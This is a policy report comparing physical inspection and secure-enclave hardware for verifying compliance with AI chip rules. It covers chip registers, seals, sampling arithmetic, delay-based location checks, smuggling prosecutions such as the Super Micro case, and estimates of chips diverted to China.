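# Governing AI chips by open inspection or by secure enclaves: what each achieves, what it costs, and when one can replace the other

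## The two approaches and the job they are meant to do

AI chips are processors designed for the huge amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Because advanced AI depends heavily on these chips, many proposals for regulating it, from domestic laws to treaties between rival states, work by controlling who has the chips and what they do with them. There are two broad ways to check whether people comply. One relies on controls that outsiders can examine, such as site visits, chip registers and power meters. The other relies on high-security hardware that keeps even its owner from secretly changing what happens inside.

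### Why chips are a point of control

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons for regulating computing power, or "compute", rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect. Sellers can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer. Compute also has a natural unit, the arithmetic operation, so a law can set a numerical threshold. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties to assess and reduce risk on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

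AI chips can also be counted, at least roughly. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published by the research group Epoch AI in January 2026, estimates that the world's stock is equivalent to more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, the data-centre chip usually used as a yardstick. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Customers were spending tens of billions of dollars a quarter on them, and together the chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen plants made chips at the more advanced scales in 2023, though this concentration may not last.

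Suppose a rule bans any training run above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so a run at the limit would occupy around 29,000 H100s for 100 days. That many chips would be hard to hide in a warehouse but much less conspicuous inside an existing fleet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and such a run would take up less than 2% of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, so the chips' owner and the developer training the model are often different firms.

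### Four things to check

Researchers use "prover" for the party that must show it follows the rule and "verifier" for the party that checks. Under a domestic law, the prover might be an AI company and the verifier a regulator. Under a treaty, the prover would be a government answering for the companies on its territory, and each government would usually be both prover and verifier.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the verifier's job into four checks, using a framework they adapted from nuclear inspection. The prover starts by declaring, in confidence, which large collections of chips it owns and what it uses them for. The verifier then has to establish that:

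1. The declared work took place as declared. A developer could report a run of 5 × 10²⁵ operations when the real one was three times as large.
2. The declared work meets the rules. An honest report can still describe a violation, for example three separate runs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations that all trained the same model and together exceed the limit.
3. Known sites do no other large-scale work. The forbidden run could sit in the unreported 2% of a fleet.
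4. No hidden sites exist. These include large numbers of chips scattered over many small locations.

If all four hold, no large-scale computing has broken the rule. "Large-scale" means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. The scheme mostly cannot detect a small model, or a handful of people running a dangerous one.

A cheating prover will look for the weakest check. If a verifier would catch 95% of false declarations, rule-breaking declared runs and secret jobs at known sites, but only 20% of hidden sites, its chance of catching a determined cheat is about 20%, because the cheat will build a hidden site. Baker and colleagues add that a prover might also split a violation between known and hidden sites, so that each part is too small for a check to detect. They suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold for each check lower than the overall limit.

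So whether a control works depends on which check it serves. A power meter, for example, gives no information about a building that nobody knows exists. Most proposals cover only some of the checks on the list, and the better ones state this limit. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way of recording the data that moves in and out of AI chips. This would provide evidence for judging declared work, but the paper leaves hidden sites to other proposals.

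### What counts as inspectable, and what counts as an enclave

An inspectable control lets the party relying on it examine its working parts with ordinary tools and skills. A secure enclave is a protected space designed so that its owner cannot secretly change or read what happens inside. Enclaves appeal largely because AI companies and governments do not want inspectors reading their models and data. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that a program, unlike an inspector, can be made to forget what it has read, because the two sides can go through its code in advance and confirm that it will release only a verdict.

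Enclaves come in three sizes. In a chip, a trusted execution environment (TEE) isolates a program and encrypts its memory. In a server, a sealed case surrounds ordinary chips and reacts if someone opens it. The largest enclave is a building. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a neutral data centre that rival states would build, maintain and guard together to run tests on secret data that neither side could take away.

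People often call the inspectable approach "accessible", which can mean either that a control is open to examination or that it is cheap enough for many parties to use. Controls often have only one of these properties. Site visits are about as open to examination as a control can be, but they take a lot of labour and can't cover every site all the time. Some leading AI chips already include TEEs, so using one more costs little, but hardly anyone outside the manufacturer can confirm that the circuits do what the manual describes. A neutral data centre would be open to examination by the states that built it, but far too expensive for anyone else to copy.

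Comparing the controls requires four more terms. A tamper-evident device keeps traces of interference that an inspector can find later. A tamper-proof device resists interference, or fails or disables itself when someone tries, though in practice real devices only make attacks harder. Secure boot is a chip feature that lets only approved system software start. The chip's vendor normally approves the software, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to give a verifier that authority. Attestation is a report, signed with a secret key inside the chip, stating which software the chip loaded. Anyone can check the signature, but a person who extracted the key could sign a false report.

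According to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), tamper-evidence can be enough where inspectors visit from time to time, but tamper-proofing matters more where they cannot.

The table lists controls roughly in order, from those that a visitor can examine to those that depend on a protected secret, though few are purely one or the other.

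| Control | Who can check that it works | Secret or seal it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Any party with permission to enter | None |
| Chip register | Anyone with the list and access to the chips | Serial numbers that stay with their chips |
| Power meter | Engineers from either side | A seal on the meter and its wiring |
| Network tap, which copies data passing along a cable | Both sides, from the design and sample devices | Guarded cabling and, in some designs, signing keys |
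| Guarded neutral data centre | The states that build and run it together | Guards, walls and control of what leaves |
| Delay-based location check, which times a chip's reply to a known server | Anyone can repeat the timing; few can examine the chip | A secret key that identifies the chip |
| Sealed server | Both sides before closing; afterwards mainly through the seal | A case that reacts to intrusion, often by wiping its keys |
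| Attestation from a TEE | Anyone can check the signature; few beyond the maker can examine the chip | A secret key placed in the chip at manufacture |
| Compliance-locked chip, which slows or stops unless rules are met | Mainly the maker | Lock circuits the owner cannot alter, and the key that signs permissions |

The neutral data centre is an enclave by any definition, but it is in the upper half because the parties that rely on it can walk around it and look at the machines. Size matters because people can guard a building and open a server, but they cannot check the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. The location check is the opposite case, with public physics and a low cost but a key that the verifier has to take on trust.

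### Who might cheat

How strong a control has to be depends on who is trying to get around it. A smuggler is the easiest opponent to picture. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, published in December 2026, covers five American prosecutions and describes companies that appeared legitimate, transit points in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. A smuggler's customer has the chips at a site no inspector visits, so traces of tampering are of little use.

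A company that wants to dodge a reporting rule, by contrast, has known premises, a licence to lose and employees who might talk. Ansari expects such firms to attack mostly through software, by altering poorly protected system code or reshaping a training run to look like something else. Existing security features can in principle stop much of this.

A state can do far more, because it has laboratories that can cut into a chip and rewire it. Doing that to thousands of chips one at a time is implausibly expensive, so Ansari worries more about a state planting a flaw during design or manufacturing, where it would spread through an entire production run. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* makes the harshest assumption. It is a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.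 In it, the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies, and the verifier may be using the inspection system to steal the prover's models.

A standard weaker than perfect security may be enough against opponents like these, and cryptography provides one. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell noted that their field usually assumed one of two kinds of opponent. "Semi-honest" parties follow the procedure but try to learn more than they should, while "malicious" ones may do anything. Protection against malicious parties was usually too slow to use. Many real parties fall in between and will cheat only if they expect not to be caught. Aumann and Lindell called them covert adversaries, and required only that a procedure catch any attempt to cheat with at least some stated probability.

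The paper's construction shows how little work this can take. One party prepares a scrambled version of a computation and sends two copies. The other party picks one at random and opens it. A sender who has rigged one copy gets caught half the time. If the sender provides ten copies and the other party opens nine, the chance rises to nine in ten. The rigged copy can still go undetected, so the method deters cheating but doesn't prevent it.

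Cankaya applies the idea to AI chips. Cheating is deterred when

*chance of detection × penalty > expected gain.*

If the penalty is four times the gain, any detection rate above 25% is enough to deter cheating. Random sampling can reach that rate without checking every record. If forbidden work makes up 1% of a site's records and the verifier can recognise it on sight, checking 300 records at random will turn up at least one example about 95% of the time. Unlike a covert attacker, who has to stay hidden every time, an attacker who does not mind exposure can try again after every failure.

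Under this formula, even certain detection will not deter cheating if the gain is larger than the penalty, and a state that expected a lasting military advantage from one secret training run might judge that it is. The formula also fits smuggling networks poorly, since the people a prosecutor can reach may not be the people who end up with the chips. Cankaya adds that attackers can rehearse on a private copy of the monitoring equipment until a trick works reliably, and that a failed check does not reveal its own cause. If a prover can blame every mismatch on a hardware fault, the penalty may never arrive, but a verifier who treats every fault as cheating will soon cause the agreement to collapse.

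### Who leans which way

CNAS favours controls built into the chip and hardened in stages. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) goes furthest, proposing thousands of small locks on each chip. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) backs add-on hardware that resists tampering even by states but has a fully open design. Cankaya leans towards parts that both sides can inspect, and wants to avoid any digital chip that both must trust. Harack and colleagues expect new devices outside the chip to arrive sooner than new features inside it, and pair them with the neutral data centre. Ansari would accept tamper-evidence backed by inspection. Baker and colleagues would combine chip features, external monitors and human sources such as whistleblowers, so that if one fails, the others still work.

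## Counting, sealing and visiting: the case for physical inspection

Physical inspection means counting chips, fixing them in place and returning to check that they are still there. The best argument for it is that the people, records and fairly simple equipment it needs already exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras in data centres immediately, while most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. They add that better access can often make up for missing technology.

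Inspection also doesn't require trusting the chip. A stolen key can make a chip seem to be somewhere else, but an inspector who sees the machine in person doesn't rely on the key. Inspection depends little on a chip's age or maker, so it covers the millions of chips already in use, including those with weak security features.

Arms control offers precedents for physical inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has for decades used seals and cameras to cover the time between its inspectors' visits. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years checking what left a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Utah. New START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 short-notice inspections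 each a year. Those inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia never let them resume. Physical inspection has the lasting weakness that it can continue only while the host country allows it.

### Following a chip from factory to scrap

Inspectors could look for secret data centres or track chips. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips, because hidden buildings may be hard to find and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Chips also pass through a narrow supply chain that outsiders can watch. The aim is a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who has held each chip, and where, since it was made.

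The register should start at the factory, where an inspector can compare the number of finished chips with the number registered. A register that starts at the first sale misses any chips secretly removed before then. For chips already sold, inspectors can't start at the factory and would have to build the list from owners' reports and their own counts.

Each chip then needs an identity that stays with it. Serial numbers appear on boxes and servers as stickers, which can come off. An inspector can get better evidence by switching the machine on and reading the number electronically, but this relies on the chip reporting it correctly.

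The main weakness at the point of sale is that buyers can hide who they are. Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in Texas in a case involving shell companies, falsified shipping papers and more than $160 million worth of chips, according to Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025). Sellers can search company filings for hidden owners. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, considers this a good screen before export but no use for monitoring afterwards.

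The next stage is shipping. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Avellar notes that location checks reveal little until someone installs the chip, so physical controls matter a lot at this stage.

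When chips are installed, inspectors can check whether the number bought fits the data centre's size and power supply. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so a buyer of 10,000 chips needs more than 12 megawatts and a building large enough to house them. Tom's Hardware reported that American officials became suspicious of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, partly because its imports did not match the capacity of the data centres it had disclosed. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, and Singapore is investigating it.

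A chip may change hands several times after that. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposed that sellers and owners notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, of every export, re-export and transfer of ownership. Without such notices, the register still lists the first buyer. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips through companies with no credentials, with the chips bundled into larger contracts.

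An owner can report a chip destroyed and keep using it, so inspectors would need to watch the destruction or collect the numbered remains. Repairs raise the same problem, because an owner can send out a working chip and take back a broken one. Tom's Hardware reports that some smugglers removed the accelerators from servers after an inspection, so a later count of the servers alone would not have shown that they were missing.

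### Seals, cameras, gates and surprise visits

Seals are a cheap way for inspectors to detect tampering between visits. Anyone can break a seal, but it is hard to replace one without leaving a trace. An inspector might loop a numbered seal through the door of a server rack, photograph a random feature of the seal, such as a pattern of scratches or glitter, and compare the photograph with the seal on the next visit. The same procedure works for shipping crates and for the housings of cameras and meters.

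Published tests of seals are discouraging. Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and later at Argonne, attacked more than 200 kinds of seal and found that one practised person with cheap tools could defeat most of them within minutes. Defeating a seal means opening it and then restoring or replacing it without inspectors noticing during their usual checks. Johnston also found that modest changes to a seal, or training inspectors to look for particular attacks, could often expose the tampering, so a seal's reliability depends on the inspector as well as the design.

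Weak seals are more useful against large thefts. To take 1,000 chips from eight-chip servers, a thief must open at least 125 servers. If each server has its own seal, and getting past a seal has a 5% chance of leaving a mark that inspectors will spot, the chance that they spot at least one is 1 − 0.95¹²⁵, or about 99.8%. This assumes that inspectors examine every seal and that the attacks succeed or fail independently. The chance could be far lower if the thief has perfected a method in private and uses it on every seal.

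Cameras can record what happens between inspectors' visits. Inspectors would point them at doors, loading bays and rack fronts, keep screens out of view, and overlap their fields of view so that each camera films another. A tamper-evident camera has a sealed case and signs or numbers its pictures, so that reviewers can tell if any are missing. People or software still have to review the pictures.

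Chips have to leave a building through a door, so guards at a monitored gate can detect removals by counting equipment in and out, weighing or X-raying crates, and matching serial numbers to the register. Whole systems are easy to catch because they are heavy. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in 2025 that nobody was diverting chips because a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons. Two senators quoted his remark in a sceptical letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). A single accelerator, however, fits in a backpack, so guards also have to search people.

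Short-notice visits give a cheating host little time to prepare. If inspectors name the building only a few hours before they arrive, the host cannot easily bring back missing servers or build convincing copies. The host still needs some warning to get visitors through security and conceal trade secrets, and negotiators would have to argue over how many hours that takes.

### How many chips to check

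Inspectors cannot open every server in a large fleet, so they check a sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of the chips on the register are missing or replaced by fakes, and the inspectors pick *n* at random. One pick misses the problem with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent picks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Therefore

*chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.*

The earlier figure of 300 checks for a 1% violation rate comes from this formula, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 4.9%. For a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the violation rate.

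| Share of listed chips missing or fake | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Sampling looks so attractive because it takes little time, even for a large fleet. The formula does not include the size of the fleet, so 300 checks work about as well for a million chips as for ten thousand. They work slightly better for a very small fleet, where inspectors who never check the same chip twice soon cover much of it. At five minutes each, 300 checks would take one person 25 hours.

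The formula assumes that the list is complete, the sample is random, and the check always recognises a violation. An incomplete list is the most serious problem, because a chip that is not on the list cannot be selected. If smugglers keep 80% of their chips off the list, even a perfect audit of the listed chips will miss that 80%.

Random checks can fail if the prover can predict or influence what gets checked, or if inspectors visit only a few sites to save on travel. Suppose a company has 100 equally large sites and all the chips at one of them are missing, which is 1% of the company's total. Inspectors who spread 300 random checks over the whole company have about a 95% chance of finding a gap. If they instead pick three sites at random and check 100 chips at each, their chance falls to 3%, because they have to pick the site with the missing chips.

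Checks can also fail to recognise a violation. If each check recognises a violation only half the time, the effective rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 checks have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. If each check recognises a violation only a tenth of the time, the chance falls to 26%. Even these figures assume that mistakes are independent. A fake server that passes one inspection will probably pass 300 inspections that use the same method, so extra checks add almost nothing. The remedy is a different kind of check, such as weighing the server or switching it on.

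Clerical errors can make an honest company look as if it has diverted chips. If 1% of the entries on its register contain such an error, 300 checks will find three mismatches on average. Inspectors then need time and authority to find out whether each chip has gone to China or been moved to another rack.

### What happened when smugglers expected inspectors

One American prosecution is an unusually good test of these assumptions. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. They were its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a broker, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The indictment alleges that a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, bought about $2.5 billion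 of servers in 2024 and 2025 and passed large quantities of them to buyers in China.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed Company-1's growing orders. They put shipments on hold and began audits, but Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and the group produced false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to Nonproarchive's account of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff to carry out an audit in 2024.

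A stricter audit followed in August 2025. This time the group allegedly filled warehouses with non-working copies of servers in Super Micro boxes. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports from the indictment that Sun expected to need about 100 people, forklift drivers, meals and a shuttle bus. He later told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses and gone smoothly. During the audit, Super Micro's compliance worker was allegedly elsewhere, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

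In December 2025 a BIS officer came to inspect. Sun and another broker allegedly reused some of the dummies, loosening stickers with a hair dryer and putting serial numbers on the copies. Sun introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions. Surveillance cameras had recorded the two men preparing the servers. The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not claim it succeeded.

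Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme.

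If the allegations are true, the company's audits failed badly because the 2024 auditor was on the smugglers' side and the August 2025 auditor was reportedly not in the building. The failure is therefore only limited evidence against physical inspection. The copies did not work, so an inspector who picked a few at random and plugged them in would have exposed them. Short-notice visits would also help, because an operation that needs 100 people and a shuttle bus would be hard to mount overnight.

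The published allegations do not report what the government officer concluded, so the case cannot tell us whether a trained officer can spot a dummy. It does show how much inspection depends on who employs the inspector, because Super Micro stood to lose a large customer if its auditors found a problem. Insiders are a risk elsewhere too. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that the people charged in Taiwan included one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro.

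### Who would do the visiting

BIS says that checking how foreign buyers use controlled goods is a critical part of its work, but it has few people to do it. Axios (2025) reported that BIS had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025 and wanted 30. By July 2026 it had 25 officials abroad, according to its head, Jeffrey Kessler. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) said the agency's enforcement arm had 299 positions and $122 million, and asked Congress for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials overseas.

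If each of the 25 completed one thorough visit a week, they would make around 1,200 visits a year, and those visits have to cover every kind of controlled export, not just AI chips. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth about 20 times the enforcement budget. In 2025, when that budget was about $55 million, CNAS wrote that smugglers had probably made more than twice that amount in profit from just three reported cases.

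More money is likely to help only gradually. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 but had no long-term plan for the workforce it needed. The administration has requested $450 million for all of BIS in 2027, up from the $235 million that the House Appropriations Committee lists for 2026. Avellar thinks even that budget would not close the gap.

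Avellar therefore keeps site visits for high-risk exports. Cheaper checks, such as location tests, would cover the rest and trigger a visit when something looked wrong. Video tours in which an auditor directs the camera would also save money, but they are easier to stage than a visit, and AI can now generate fake footage. Avellar also suggests accrediting independent auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Given the "friendly" auditor, who chose and paid them would matter a great deal.

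Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren want to go much further. In the letter that mentions Huang's remark, they asked BIS to review all licences covering advanced Nvidia chips for China and for intermediaries in Southeast Asia, and not to reauthorise any until it had verified the users in person. With its current staff, BIS could hold up legal trade for a long time by doing this.

### What a visit cannot show

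Inspectors who find every chip in the right place with its seal intact still do not know what the chips are computing, because a rack of servers training a forbidden model looks and sounds much like one answering customers' questions. Counting mainly helps with one of the four checks a verifier has to make, that no chips have gone to a hidden site. It provides very little evidence that declared work took place as declared or met the rules, and it can't rule out secret work on chips that are all present.

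Inspectors can still check how the chips are wired together. Training a model across many chips usually requires exchanging huge amounts of data, while answering questions in text requires very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Each group could run an existing model but could not efficiently join a large training run. An inspector can follow the cables and seal the slow connection without reading anyone's code. The limit would weaken if developers found ways to train with much less communication, and Scher and Thiergart expect such progress.

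An inspector can also confirm that a chip is off without knowing anything about the software, because a disconnected power cable and a seal are enough.

### A treaty that relies on inspectors

A draft treaty published in November 2025, also from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, builds on these facts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI much more capable than humans. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Several models of 2025 were already over the upper limit, DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of about four.

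Limits this low are hard to enforce by sampling. On the assumptions used earlier for an H100, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 290 chips for 100 days. Those chips would be 0.017% of a fleet of 1.7 million, and inspectors would need about 17,600 random checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that they were gone. Counting would not detect chips that stayed in place and did forbidden work.

The draft proposes gathering the chips at declared sites and stationing inspectors there with continuing physical access. Governments would find existing chips through company reports, supply-chain records, intelligence and short-notice inspections, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. If the available checks could not give enough assurance about what chips were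 doing, their owners would have to power them off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off.

The 16-chip allowance leaves some room for cheating. Sixteen H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but only 18 days to pass 10²², the point at which a run needs approval. Many such groups of chips linked over the internet could do far more. The draft partly addresses this by banning some AI research, and interviews and whistleblowers would help to enforce the bans.

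Powering chips off could also stop harmless work, such as running a hospital's software or a chatbot. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would give up some benefits of AI and impose costs on industry, and that the political will for it does not exist. They also do not want to depend on inspectors forever, so the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips that would let owners use more of their hardware for permitted work with fewer inspections.

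## Checking where chips are by timing their replies

A verifier can check roughly where a chip is by measuring how long it takes to answer a message over the internet. BIS's few officials abroad can visit only a small fraction of the places that hold American chips, but a server could check every connected chip daily.

### How the check works

A delay-based location check uses "landmarks", which are servers at places the verifier knows for certain. It has four steps:

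1. The landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the right chip signed the right number.
4. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance the chip could be from the landmark.

The signal has to travel out and back, so

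*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.*

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. In a 5-millisecond round trip it could cover 1,500 km, so the chip must be within 750 km. In ordinary glass fibre, light slows to about 200 km per millisecond, so the limit falls to about 500 km. A cautious verifier would use 750 km, because an owner might pay for a faster route, such as a radio link. The chip is usually much closer than either limit, since cables bend, routers cause delays and signing takes time.

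The closer a chip's claimed location is to the country a verifier wants to rule out, the more precise the timing must be. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore landmark in under 17 milliseconds. A chip in southern Malaysia should beat that easily, even over a poor connection. Verification is much harder in northern Vietnam because Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border. A landmark in Hanoi would need to receive a reply within about a millisecond to rule out China.

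Several landmarks narrow down a chip's location more than one does, because the chip must be within the maximum distance set by each reply time. According to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, and a system aimed at known smuggling routes would need fewer. Satellite positioning (GPS) is more precise, but its signals often can't get through data-centre walls and are easier to fake.

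### Late replies and missing replies

An owner can always delay a chip's reply, which widens the range of places where the chip could be. But no signal can travel faster than light, so a smuggler cannot fake a reply quick enough to prove that a chip in Shenzhen is in Malaysia. At most, the smuggler can widen the range until it includes both places. AI Frontiers points out that the range might then span the whole globe, which would itself be a warning sign.

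A smuggler could also put a helper computer next to the landmark. Without the chip's key, the helper would have to forward the challenge to the real chip and wait for the signature, so the delay would still show. The random number prevents the smuggler from collecting signatures in advance.

Hoefer (2025) argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that owners could fairly easily route location signals through other networks or disable them. Rerouting would fool a system that guesses location from a network address, but it can only lengthen a timed reply. Disabling the signal is a more serious problem, because a missing reply doesn't distinguish a smuggled chip that never goes online from a broken chip, one still in its box, or one in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security.

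A quick reply is therefore strong evidence of a chip's location, while a late or missing one is only a reason to investigate. Suppose a verifier monitors a million exported chips, and each month one in a thousand fails to reply on time for innocent reasons. That makes 1,000 false alarms a month. If each of BIS's 25 officials abroad made one visit a week, they could make only about 100 visits a month. Many alarms would come from the same buildings, so one visit could settle several. But if nobody followed up the alarms, a smuggler could avoid detection by disconnecting the chips.

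### The secret inside the chip

The check locates the key, not the chip itself. If a smuggler extracts the key and puts it in a cheap computer near the landmark, that computer can answer on time and pass the check while the chip runs in China. So this cheap, mostly inspectable control depends on a very small secure enclave, the part of the chip that holds the key.

James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's public documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is small and hard to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. In their 2026 conference paper, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel still regard extraction by someone with physical access as a real weakness.

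The cost of extracting a key from each chip matters more than whether a laboratory can do it once. If every chip has its own key, stealing one key hides one chip. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the original price. For an H100 costing about $31,000, that is a premium of roughly $15,000 to $31,000, which also has to cover bribes, shipping and the smuggler's profit. An extraction method that cost $50,000 a chip would wipe out the gain, but one that cost $500 would barely reduce it. A flaw that exposed many keys at once would be worse, because every affected chip could pass the location check from anywhere.

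Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints, physical features that differ from one chip to the next, instead of by stored keys. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. The tests don't show how often two chips in a fleet of millions would have fingerprints that look alike.

Even a genuine reply doesn't reveal who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent processors in Malaysia over the internet, which American export rules generally allow, and all of those processors would pass the location check. Among the verifier's four checks, timing helps with finding known chips that have been moved to hidden sites. It can't find chips missing from the register or show what any chip is computing.

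### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of diverted chips from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it added up public allegations about diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of these. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

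The researchers then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to account for undetected cases. They assumed that 10% to 80% of diversion had been detected, with 25% as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. If 200,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%. The median estimate from the export side was about 530,000.

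At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling, which gave a median of about 700,000 chips. The final figure combines the two estimates, with more weight on the export side because its cases are better documented.

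The closeness of the two results offers little reassurance, because their ranges are so wide that they would have overlapped anyway. Other published estimates aren't fully independent either. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by extending an earlier CNAS estimate. Epoch AI also used the CNAS method for the Chinese side of its own estimate.

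Customs records are more independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs errors could explain part of the gap, but its size makes it hard to believe that smuggling is trivial.

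Location checks would mainly help with chips exported in the future. They would do little about the chips already in China, because those would need an update to their built-in software, and a smuggler's customer has no reason to install it.

### What the check would cost

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gave an early and very low estimate of under $1 million to set up and run a software-only system for several years. It suggested that chip designers start with the chips most at risk of diversion.

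A worldwide network would cost more. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Renting existing cloud servers, as a demonstration on H100s did, might be cheaper. Even the top figure is only about a tenth of BIS's $122 million enforcement budget. The estimate leaves out the cost of following up alarms, which could easily be more than the cost of the servers.

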